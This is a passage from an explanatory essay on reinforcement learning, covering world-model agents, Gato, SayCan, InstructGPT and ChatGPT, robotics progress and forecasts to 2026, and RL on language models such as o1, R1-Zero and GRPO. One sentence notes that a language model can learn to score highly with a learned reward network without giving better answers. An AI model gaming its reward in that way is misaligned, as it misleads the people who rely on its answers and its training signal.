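| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Practice during RL | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |
| Computing | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, for pretraining alone | 1 graphics processor for 9 days |

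DreamerV3 shows that the diamond task does not require human data, though its simpler controls account for part of its success. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and ordinary PPO with the same controls, giving a point for each of 12 milestones. DreamerV3 scored 9.1 on average and PPO scored 5.1. Starting from random weights, even PPO made some progress with these controls, while OpenAI's agent, which used a mouse and keyboard, could hardly collect wood.

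DreamerV3 also owed most of its performance to reconstructing the screen, and less to predicting rewards. It learned from scratch, but largely by the kind of prediction that LeCun had called the bulk of the cake. A later version, Dreamer 4, combined the two approaches. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play, and according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it used 100 times less data than VPT.

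Other games gave similar results. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* (2023) describes experiments by Victor Zhong of the University of Washington and his colleagues, who compared pretrained agents with agents that started from scratch in five game-like settings. Pretraining helped only slightly in the simple settings, but in NetHack the pretrained agent learned many times faster and reached a level that the other never did.

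### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato applied the training method of language models to actions. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into tokens and trained one network of 1.2 billion weights to predict the text and the actions. Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a physical robot arm.

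On a scale where random play is 0% and expert play is 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Most of the experts were RL agents, each trained on its own task, and their recorded play made up most of Gato's training data. They still outperformed Gato on Atari. Gato was general in that it did many tasks with one set of weights, but it did not remove the need for RL in each new environment.

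Reed and colleagues also tested whether the text and images helped Gato learn to act. They pretrained smaller versions on different data, then gave them a limited number of demonstrations of four new tasks. Pretraining on text and images alone helped in a 3D world with natural-looking scenes, had no effect on balancing a pole, and made a simulated robot worse at assembling parts. On the Atari game *Boxing*, a network that started from random weights outperformed all the pretrained ones.

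Experience with similar actions transferred better. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated demonstrations, it succeeded 60% of the time on the physical robot, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. *RoboCat* (2023) extended Gato's training procedure to 253 robot tasks and had the agent generate some of its own training data. Adapting it to a new physical task still took 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations.

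### Language models in the kitchen

Google's SayCan used a language model for planning and left the movements to other networks. A person might tell a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model knows what people usually do about spills, but it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore gave it a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and scored each one by

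p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill will succeed, given what the robot sees)

The first probability came from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. The second came from a value function trained by RL. Suppose PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. If no sponge is in view, the value function might give them 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.025 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge first. After each skill, the program adds it to the plan and scores the whole list again.

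Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, it planned correctly only 67% of the time. With a smaller language model, FLAN, it completed 61% of the tasks in the mock kitchen, so using a better language model improved the robot's performance without new robot data.

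The researchers also tried two versions without a language model for planning, which completed 0% and 9% of the tasks. These were weak baselines because they had to match a whole request to a policy trained on short commands. The result still shows that SayCan's knowledge of what to do came from its language model. QT-Opt, for example, could not have learned from grasping practice that a spill should be cleaned up with a sponge.

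SayCan learned its value functions through RL, using the MT-Opt method, but its robots moved more successfully when they imitated human demonstrations. Google's next robot system relied entirely on imitation. For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained one network on about 130,000 demonstrations, which people gave by remotely controlling 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 used a pretrained image network to process the camera pictures and a pretrained language network to encode the instruction. It could follow over 700 instructions given in words, whereas MT-Opt had picked from a list of 12 tasks. However, RT-1's developers still had to collect the demonstrations on robots.

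### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

A model trained to predict web text does not necessarily do what its user asks. It may continue a question with more questions, because such lists are common on the web. In 2022 OpenAI used RL to correct this in InstructGPT, a modified GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them.
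2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer.
3. RL trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in step 1.

The reward model learns from the difference between two scores. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

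1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Step 3 used PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and the robot hand. This time training started from a policy that already wrote fluent and often correct answers, so almost every attempt provided some learning signal. The learned reward also partly answered Etzioni's 2017 objection that language has no clear objective function, because people could recognise a better summary without being able to define one.

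People preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RL produced only part of this improvement, since imitating human answers in step 1 had already improved the model a lot. RL mainly changed how the model used knowledge it already had. The RL stage took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used for pretraining.

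ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, applied a similar method to conversation. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web interface, and says that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would be. Six months earlier, he had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models, a prediction he later called his most important wrong one.

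### People and computing power

Several researchers who worked on these papers had come from reinforcement learning. Baker had led the hide-and-seek paper, Akkaya the Rubik's cube paper and Ecoffet the work on Go-Explore. All three worked on VPT after OpenAI closed its robotics team. Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, co-wrote the Gato paper. At Google, Irpan and Jang both worked on SayCan, and Dmitry Kalashnikov, who was first author on QT-Opt and MT-Opt, worked on RT-1.

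OpenAI's largest training runs also shifted from RL to language-model pretraining. Training GPT-3 took nearly five times as much computing as updating OpenAI Five's network had by April 2019, though the gap would be smaller if the computing used to play the games were included. In 2019, Schulman said GPT-2 had "increased our love of scaling things up" and had changed his colleagues' view of which problems they could soon solve. He still worked on RL, and called its need for so much experience one of the big weaknesses of existing AI systems.

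DeepMind had the computing power to build GPT-3 first. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of GPT-3's total. Branwen, an outside observer guessing at DeepMind's reasons, blamed a lack of belief in scaling. By 2022, however, the company had built several large language models, including Gopher and Chinchilla.

After ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and focused the combined group on Gemini, a competing language model. Branwen later wrote that this ended the research on Gato, which is somewhat too strong, since DeepMind published *RoboCat* in June 2023, two months after Google announced the merger.

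## How the predictions turned out

By December 2026, AI had achieved most of what OpenAI's leaders predicted in 2017 and 2018, but often years late and sometimes by methods they had not expected. The table scores Sutskever's four three-year predictions, his shortest timeline for AGI, and OpenAI's short-term targets.

| Claim | Deadline | At the deadline | End of 2022 | December 2026 | Method that achieved it |
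|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Strong, but easy to exploit | Met in August 2017, with some weaknesses | Met | Self-play from scratch |
| Rubik's cube on the physical hand | September 2017 | Not met | Met in October 2019, unreliably | Met | RL in simulation, plus a conventional solver |
| Robot hand solves a cube, spins a pen or rotates balls | December 2017 | Not met | Met by the same cube result | Met | As above |
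| Beat *Montezuma's Revenge* | "Shortly" after April 2018 | Average human score passed in October 2018 | Met | Met | Deep RL with a novelty bonus |
| Complete solution to adversarial examples | August 2017 | Not met | Not met | Not met | None |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Partly met by GPT-3 | Met by ChatGPT | Met | Pretraining, then RL from human feedback |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Not met | About average among human entrants | Met | Pretrained models with RL |
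| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Not met | Not met | Met | Pretrained models with RL |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Not met | Not met | Not met | None |
| AGI, on the fastest schedule | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Not met | Not yet due | Not met | None |

OpenAI came close to its deadlines when the whole task took place inside a simulator or a game. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever reported on 12 July 2017 that the Dota bot had beaten its best test player but people could exploit it "by playing weirdly". Eight days later he wrote that unconventional strategies no longer worked against it. The bot beat Dendi in August, a month late, but visitors to the same tournament then beat it with unconventional strategies.

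OpenAI's simulated hand could already solve a Rubik's cube in July 2017, but the physical hand took another 27 months. OpenAI also switched from Hindsight Experience Replay to PPO with heavily randomized simulations.

Adversarial examples are an exception, because they exist entirely in software and still have no complete solution. A defence has to work against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so training against a fixed test is not enough.

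Of the four larger predictions, the one about convincing chatbots came true first. GPT-3 appeared two months before the deadline, though no chatbot convinced the public until late 2022. Sutskever had added that none would pass the Turing test, which was true in 2020. But in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a character.

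AI systems succeeded at programming contests and theorem proving five to six years later than predicted. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode, a model pretrained on computer code, performed about as well as the average contest entrant. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the leading university programming contest, which no human team managed. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades.

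Sutskever's AGI timeline depended on hardware becoming 10,000 times faster, which did not happen. Nvidia's leading training chip performed about 125 trillion operations per second in 2017 and about 1,000 trillion in 2022, an eightfold gain. Companies made up part of the difference by using many more chips.

### Robotics in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots could do 14 practical tasks without human control. They chose the best robot for each task, whether or not it was humanoid.

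| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Working in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits, even in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
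| Only fragments demonstrated | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots fold laundry more reliably when the items vary less. A robot from the company DYNA folded napkins for 24 hours with 99.4% success, and DYNA's robots have folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers. Household clothes are harder to fold. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. On a set of difficult chores, including turning a key, its robots succeeded about 52% of the time.

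Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. Laundry and tidying are partial exceptions, since Physical Intelligence's robots have done both in homes outside their training data. But even there, nobody had shown that a robot could cope with an unfamiliar appliance or with dried food instead of fresh. Navigation is more advanced because a robot can cross a room despite small errors, such as being 10 cm off course, that would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

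In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a model that controls an entire humanoid robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The robot can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf, and its five-fingered hands can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. A smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples, a large improvement on earlier transfer between robots. Parada says that the robots still need to move faster and that their hands are not yet as quick or precise as human hands.

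Outside researchers were less impressed with the field as a whole. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that the most advanced robots could do complex tasks they had seen before but were highly likely to fail at others. It also reported, as a hopeful sign, that Physical Intelligence's newest model, π0.7, nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. In January, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said humanoid robots would match human ability within the year, but with a few weeks left, they are still far from it.

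Sales of humanoid robots have grown much faster than their usefulness. In August, The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reported that Chinese companies would probably sell 50,000 humanoids in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. It judged that the companies had largely mastered the hardware but not the software. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, a maker of robot cameras explains that many of the robots on show depend on a remote human operator or perform one narrow task. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming*, from late November 2026, is more optimistic, suggesting that homes may be the first place they are used. That may prove right, but the evidence from 2026 is much stronger for robots that do single chores than for one that can run a household.

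### How the leading robots learn

Every leading company working on the hardest tasks in Rivière and Denain's review starts with a pretrained model. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind use vision-language-action models, which are pretrained on images and text and then trained to output movements. The company 1X starts with a model that generates video, and Skild AI pretrains its model in simulations of many different robots.

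Most of these systems then learn their tasks by imitating human demonstrations. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with networks trained separately for each task, using 1,800 trials on physical robots and 47,000 in simulation. After further training on the tasks, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task networks on nearly all the tasks.

Developers use RL in these robots in two main ways. They still use it in simulation to teach balance, walking and acrobatics, as the ETH Zurich group did with ANYmal. They also use it to improve a pretrained model that can already do a task some of the time. ByteDance's GR-RL, for example, used RL to train a pretrained model to thread shoelaces through eyelets, which it did with 83% success at about a fifth of human speed. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that practice with RL had more than doubled its robots'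 speed on some of their hardest tasks. So the leading systems for handling objects combine pretraining, imitation and a later stage of RL, as chatbots do.

Robots have far less data to learn from than chatbots. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens used to train one of Meta's language models with about one million recorded episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of robot data. An episode contains many images and movements, so the units differ, but the gap is still enormous. Researchers disagree about whether closing it would be enough. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told MIT Technology Review that the premise was fundamentally flawed, and LeCun argued that methods that work for language do not work for robots. The results from Toyota and Physical Intelligence suggest that pretraining does help, but they cannot show how much additional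 data would improve it.

### Whether deep RL stalled

Deep RL kept improving after AlphaZero, as the results from EfficientZero, ANYmal and XLand show. By 2022 researchers had also applied it to several other problems outside games.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to keep extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. The researchers trained a network in a physics simulator to adjust the voltages of a tokamak's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, rewarding it for how closely the plasma matched a chosen shape, position and current. The network then controlled the real tokamak, in Switzerland, with no further training. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the machine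 at once.

AlphaTensor applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Multiplying two 2-by-2 grids of numbers, called matrices, normally takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for such shortcuts into a game for one player:

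1. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication.
2. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication, and costs one point.
3. The game ends when every number on the board is zero. The moves then form a correct algorithm, and fewer moves mean a faster one.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, though the method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The agent learned both from its own play and from solved examples, which the researchers easily generated by choosing random moves and adding up their arrays to get a starting board.

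A third case was navigation for high-altitude balloons, which steer by rising or sinking into winds that blow in different directions. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller on simulated winds based on past weather. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, it kept balloons near their targets better than the controller the company Loon had been using.

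Each of these projects had either a good simulator or an exact way to check the result. The plasma and balloon controllers could train in simulation before running on expensive equipment, and AlphaTensor could verify any algorithm by checking that the remaining entries were all zero. QT-Opt had learned without a simulator, but it needed an automatic check and months of training.

Deep RL as a whole therefore did not stall, though it is fair to say that the attempt to build general agents by learning from scratch did. Learning from scratch made little headway on household robots, real websites and language, where developers had neither an accurate simulator nor an exact way to check results.

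### What experts expected in 2016

OpenAI's leaders were unusually confident, so a survey of ordinary researchers is a useful comparison. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey asked about 32 specific milestones, and at least 24 people answered about each one. For some of these milestones, the table shows the year by which the researchers thought AI had an even chance of reaching them.

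| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Not met by 2023, though AlphaStar came fairly close |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Probably 2020, but disputed |
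| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Partly met in 2026 |

The Putnam date comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a pretrained model further trained with RL, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The theorem milestone also requires AI to think of the theorems itself, so a proof of a well-known open problem is not enough to meet it.

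Whether the Atari milestone was met depends on how strictly one reads the question. Katja Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought Agent57 had more likely than not met it, about five years ahead of the median forecast. She had to decide whether the 57 benchmark games could stand for all Atari games and whether the human players counted as professional testers. Two later reviews scored the milestone as unmet.

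One of those reviews, by Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities, found that ten of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, when the experts' forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Moving all their dates further away or closer by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, it rose to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first. Even so, he found that text and code had advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

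Luck may explain much of the good overall score. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared it with the results of a summer 2022 survey that asked a mostly new group of experts the same questions. These experts expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but in the reviewers' judgement ChatGPT met all five about three months later. They also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already met, such as winning at poker. AI was barely more likely to achieve the tasks these experts expected soonest than the others.

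Alexander suggests that people often give a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current date. Over six years, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. "About six years" was a good answer for many tasks in 2016 but not in 2022. Another sign of improvised answers is that respondents to the original survey expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years, but to be able to take over every job in 122.

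### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, published his predictions on 1 January 2018, when enthusiasm for AlphaZero was at its height. He has reviewed them every year since. In most of them, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in some he also gives a latest date. His most recent review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, is from mid-2026.

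| Prediction | Brooks's date | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into repeated patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
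| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, products from 2030 | No demonstration; later dates "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |

Brooks was much closer than Sutskever on robotics. In mid-2026 he declared his 2028 dates for delivery and elder care safe, because he saw no chance of robots doing either job by then. But his robot predictions are easier to get right than Sutskever's, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct even if no such robot is ever built. Brooks thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

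His record on language models is weaker. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) called GPT-3 one of the "overhyped stupidities" of the period and saw no big milestone in AI in 2020. ChatGPT, built on a descendant of GPT-3, appeared less than two years later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that something big would appear from 2023 onward and that its key paper already existed, but not what it would be. Counting even this as a success is generous, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep neural networks.

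### Wrong dates, methods and order

Optimists and skeptics both got dates wrong. Sutskever's dates for robotics, theorems, programming contests and AGI were too early, and so was Brockman's expectation that OpenAI would solve safety in broad strokes by 2021. Brooks's date for conversational agents was also too early, by his own account. The experts surveyed in 2016 gave a date for the Putnam contest that was about 25 years too late, and those surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were years too late for things ChatGPT could do. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI would take centuries can't be judged yet, but progress since 2017 has been far faster than the past rates he extrapolated.

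Some predictions were also wrong about the method. Sutskever and Brockman expected the main breakthrough to come from self-play among many agents, but it came from predicting text. DeepMind had named protein folding as a possible use for techniques like AlphaGo Zero's. Its AlphaFold 2 did learn to predict protein shapes in 2020, but it learned mainly from shapes scientists had already measured and did not use RL.

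Some skeptics also misjudged the alternatives. Etzioni was right that self-play would not carry over directly to language, but the lack of a clear objective did not hold RL back in language for long. Brooks underestimated GPT-3. Irpan suggested in 2018 that RL could be used as a fine-tuning step, which is close to what happened, though he did not foresee the role of text. LeCun's cake analogy was the best early description of the systems that succeeded by 2022.

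AI mastered difficult mathematics before household chores, the reverse of what some forecasters expected. Sutskever gave robotics and theorem-proving the same three-year timeline. The experts of 2016 expected robots to fold laundry in 2022 and AI to earn top Putnam scores in 2050, but AI earned those scores while robots still struggled to fold jeans. Etzioni expected AlphaGo Zero's approach to fail in both language and robotics, yet language advanced years ahead of robotics. Brooks was more accurate about the order, as he expected capable conversational agents well before capable home robots.

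The mistake is understandable, because most adults find laundry easy and the Putnam almost impossible. But a computer can check a proof exactly, and people had already written down plenty of mathematics for a model to learn from. Nobody had a comparable record of the hand movements used to fold a shirt, so robotics companies have had to collect one, mostly by having people demonstrate the job.

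## Reinforcement learning on top of language models, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, developers trained language models on a large scale with verifiable rewards, which a computer assigns through automatic checks, such as checking a calculation or running code. In the usual version, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. In InstructGPT, the reward came from a network that predicted human preferences, and a language model can learn to score highly with such a network without giving better answers.

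### o1 and R1-Zero

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a language model it had trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam used to select students for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more RL and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI published charts of these gains but not the training method.

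In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it used RL to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had only been pretrained, into R1-Zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this "pure reinforcement learning". The term means something different than it did for AlphaZero because, although DeepSeek skipped the step in which a model imitates worked solutions, the network had already learned from trillions of tokens of text.

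R1-Zero's reward came from fixed rules. A program compared its answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, ran its code, and checked that it had put its reasoning in the right place. During training, its success rate on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% for single answers. It reached 86.7% when it answered each problem 64 times and only the most common answer counted. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, gives 77.9% for single answers.

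According to the *Nature* version, training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games of Go that AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. The training took about 4% as many processor-hours as pretraining the base model.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to stop and recheck its steps without being shown how. DeepSeek presented this as a skill that had emerged from RL, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a March 2025 paper, found that the base model already wrote such self-corrections before any RL.

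R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, often English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied RL, the same order used for the first AlphaGo. It next collected about 800,000 samples, including the model's own best answers, for another round of imitation. A final round of RL used both automatic checks and learned human preferences.

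### How the training works

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats the following steps:

1. The program gives the model a problem that has a checkable answer.
2. The model writes a group of attempts. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
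5. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. As in PPO, there is a limit on how far one batch can change the policy.

PPO calculates an action's advantage by comparing the result with a forecast from a second network. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the cost of training another large network. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it calculates the advantage from the average and spread of the rewards in the group. For attempt i in a group of G attempts, the advantage is

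Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where R is the reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

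If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, just as ANYmal's trainers needed terrain that the robot could sometimes cross.

### The 20 choices again

A pretrained model changes the arithmetic of sparse rewards. In the earlier example of 20 choices with 10 options each, an agent choosing at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries. Suppose a pretrained model already gives each right choice a probability of 0.8. Its chance of success is

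0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115

or about once in 87 tries. A group of 16 attempts then has a 17% chance of containing at least one success, so about one group in six provides something to reinforce. Each attempt carries about 0.09 bits of information on average. This is still very little, but it is more than 10¹⁷ times as much as the random agent gets.

When a model must make 20 right choices in a row to solve a problem, a small improvement in each choice can greatly raise its success rate. If training raises the probability of each right choice from 0.8 to 0.9, the success rate rises from about 1% to 12%, and at 0.95 it reaches 36%. This may help explain how R1-Zero improved so much with relatively little training.

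The credit assignment problem remains. A typical failed attempt in this example has about 16 right choices, and training makes those less likely along with the wrong ones. The method still works because successful attempts contain only right choices, while failed ones include some wrong ones, so the probability of right choices rises on average.

The calculation also shows how much RL depends on pretraining. If the model gave each right choice a probability of 0.3, it would succeed about once in 29 billion tries, and RL would have almost no successes to reinforce.

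### Does RL add new abilities?

RL can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes, so it might just make the model more consistent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

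The number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | One attempt per problem | 100 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 99% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

After RL, this model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve one of the problems.

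Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes in mathematics, so the researchers read their solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. Unlike RL, training on solutions written by a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

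*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provided even more striking evidence that RL can bring out existing skills. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. The random rewards had strengthened the model's existing habit of working through problems in computer code. They mostly failed to improve models from other families, so the result is a reason for caution about findings from Qwen models, which many RL papers used, and does not show that rewards are generally unimportant.

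In *ProRL*, the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank after training, as Yue and colleagues had found.

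Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model's skill is new, because nobody can search all the text it was trained on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They taught a model what each function did, then used RL to train it on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model could then solve problems with longer chains of functions than it had been trained on. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. RL therefore taught the model to combine skills, but the model had to know the individual skills first.

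*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also used artificial problems, so the researchers could control everything their models saw in pretraining. RL expanded what a model could solve only when the model practised on problems slightly harder than those it had mastered. It added little on problems the model could already solve or that were far too hard.

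*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this idea. It accepts that standard RL lacks a way past the base model's limits, because the model never earns a reward on the problems that most require new reasoning. It proposes a curriculum that orders problems so that success on some brings harder ones within reach. The paper argues that a model trained this way can solve previously unsolved problems with the same number of attempts.

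These findings are compatible, because ordinary RL on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, while longer and more varied training can build new combinations of its skills. Asking whether an ability was "already there" also becomes less meaningful as the number of attempts grows. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. This would not show that it already had the ability, just as AlphaZero's initial random network would eventually have played a perfect game of chess without having any skill at it.

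### How gains grow with computing power

The loss in pretraining falls smoothly as computing power grows, and researchers wanted to know whether RL on language models was equally predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on this question for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

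R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, and C is the computing power used. C_mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 processor-hours and B is 1, it reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, about 47% after 20,000 and 52% after 40,000. Each further doubling adds less as the model approaches its ceiling.

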